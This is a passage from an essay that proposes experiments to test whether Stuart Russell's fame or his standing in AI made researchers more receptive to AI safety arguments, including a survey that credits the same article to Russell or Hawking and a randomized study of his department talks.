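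A better experiment would separate the effect of Russell's fame from that of his position in AI. It could use the 2014 article on *Transcendence*, which Russell and Stephen Hawking both signed, so experimenters could truthfully credit it to either. They could show it to four groups: with no author, as an article by Russell, as an article by Russell with a note about his textbook, and as an article by Hawking. If researchers responded better to Russell than to the much more famous Hawking, his standing in AI would be the most likely reason. If the note about the textbook made a difference, that would suggest his credentials specifically mattered. The experimenters would also have to ask at the end who had recognized the article, since those people would already know who signed it, whichever group they were in.

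In Vael Gates's small study, the essay that AI Impacts excerpted ranked only fifth of eight. This is a small hint that a famous name is not enough to win over researchers, though the pieces differed in content as well as authorship.

A survey experiment would measure only researchers' first reactions. Russell wanted them to change their work, which would take longer to test. If more departments invited him than he could visit, the organizers could pick at random which ones he visited and send a less well-known speaker to give the same talk at the others. They could then compare how many people in each department later started safety projects, supervised students in the subject or applied for grants. The study would have to follow people for several years, because some change their work slowly. Bengio read *Human Compatible* before it came out in October 2019 and changed course in 2023, so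 a study that ended after a year or two would have missed the change.
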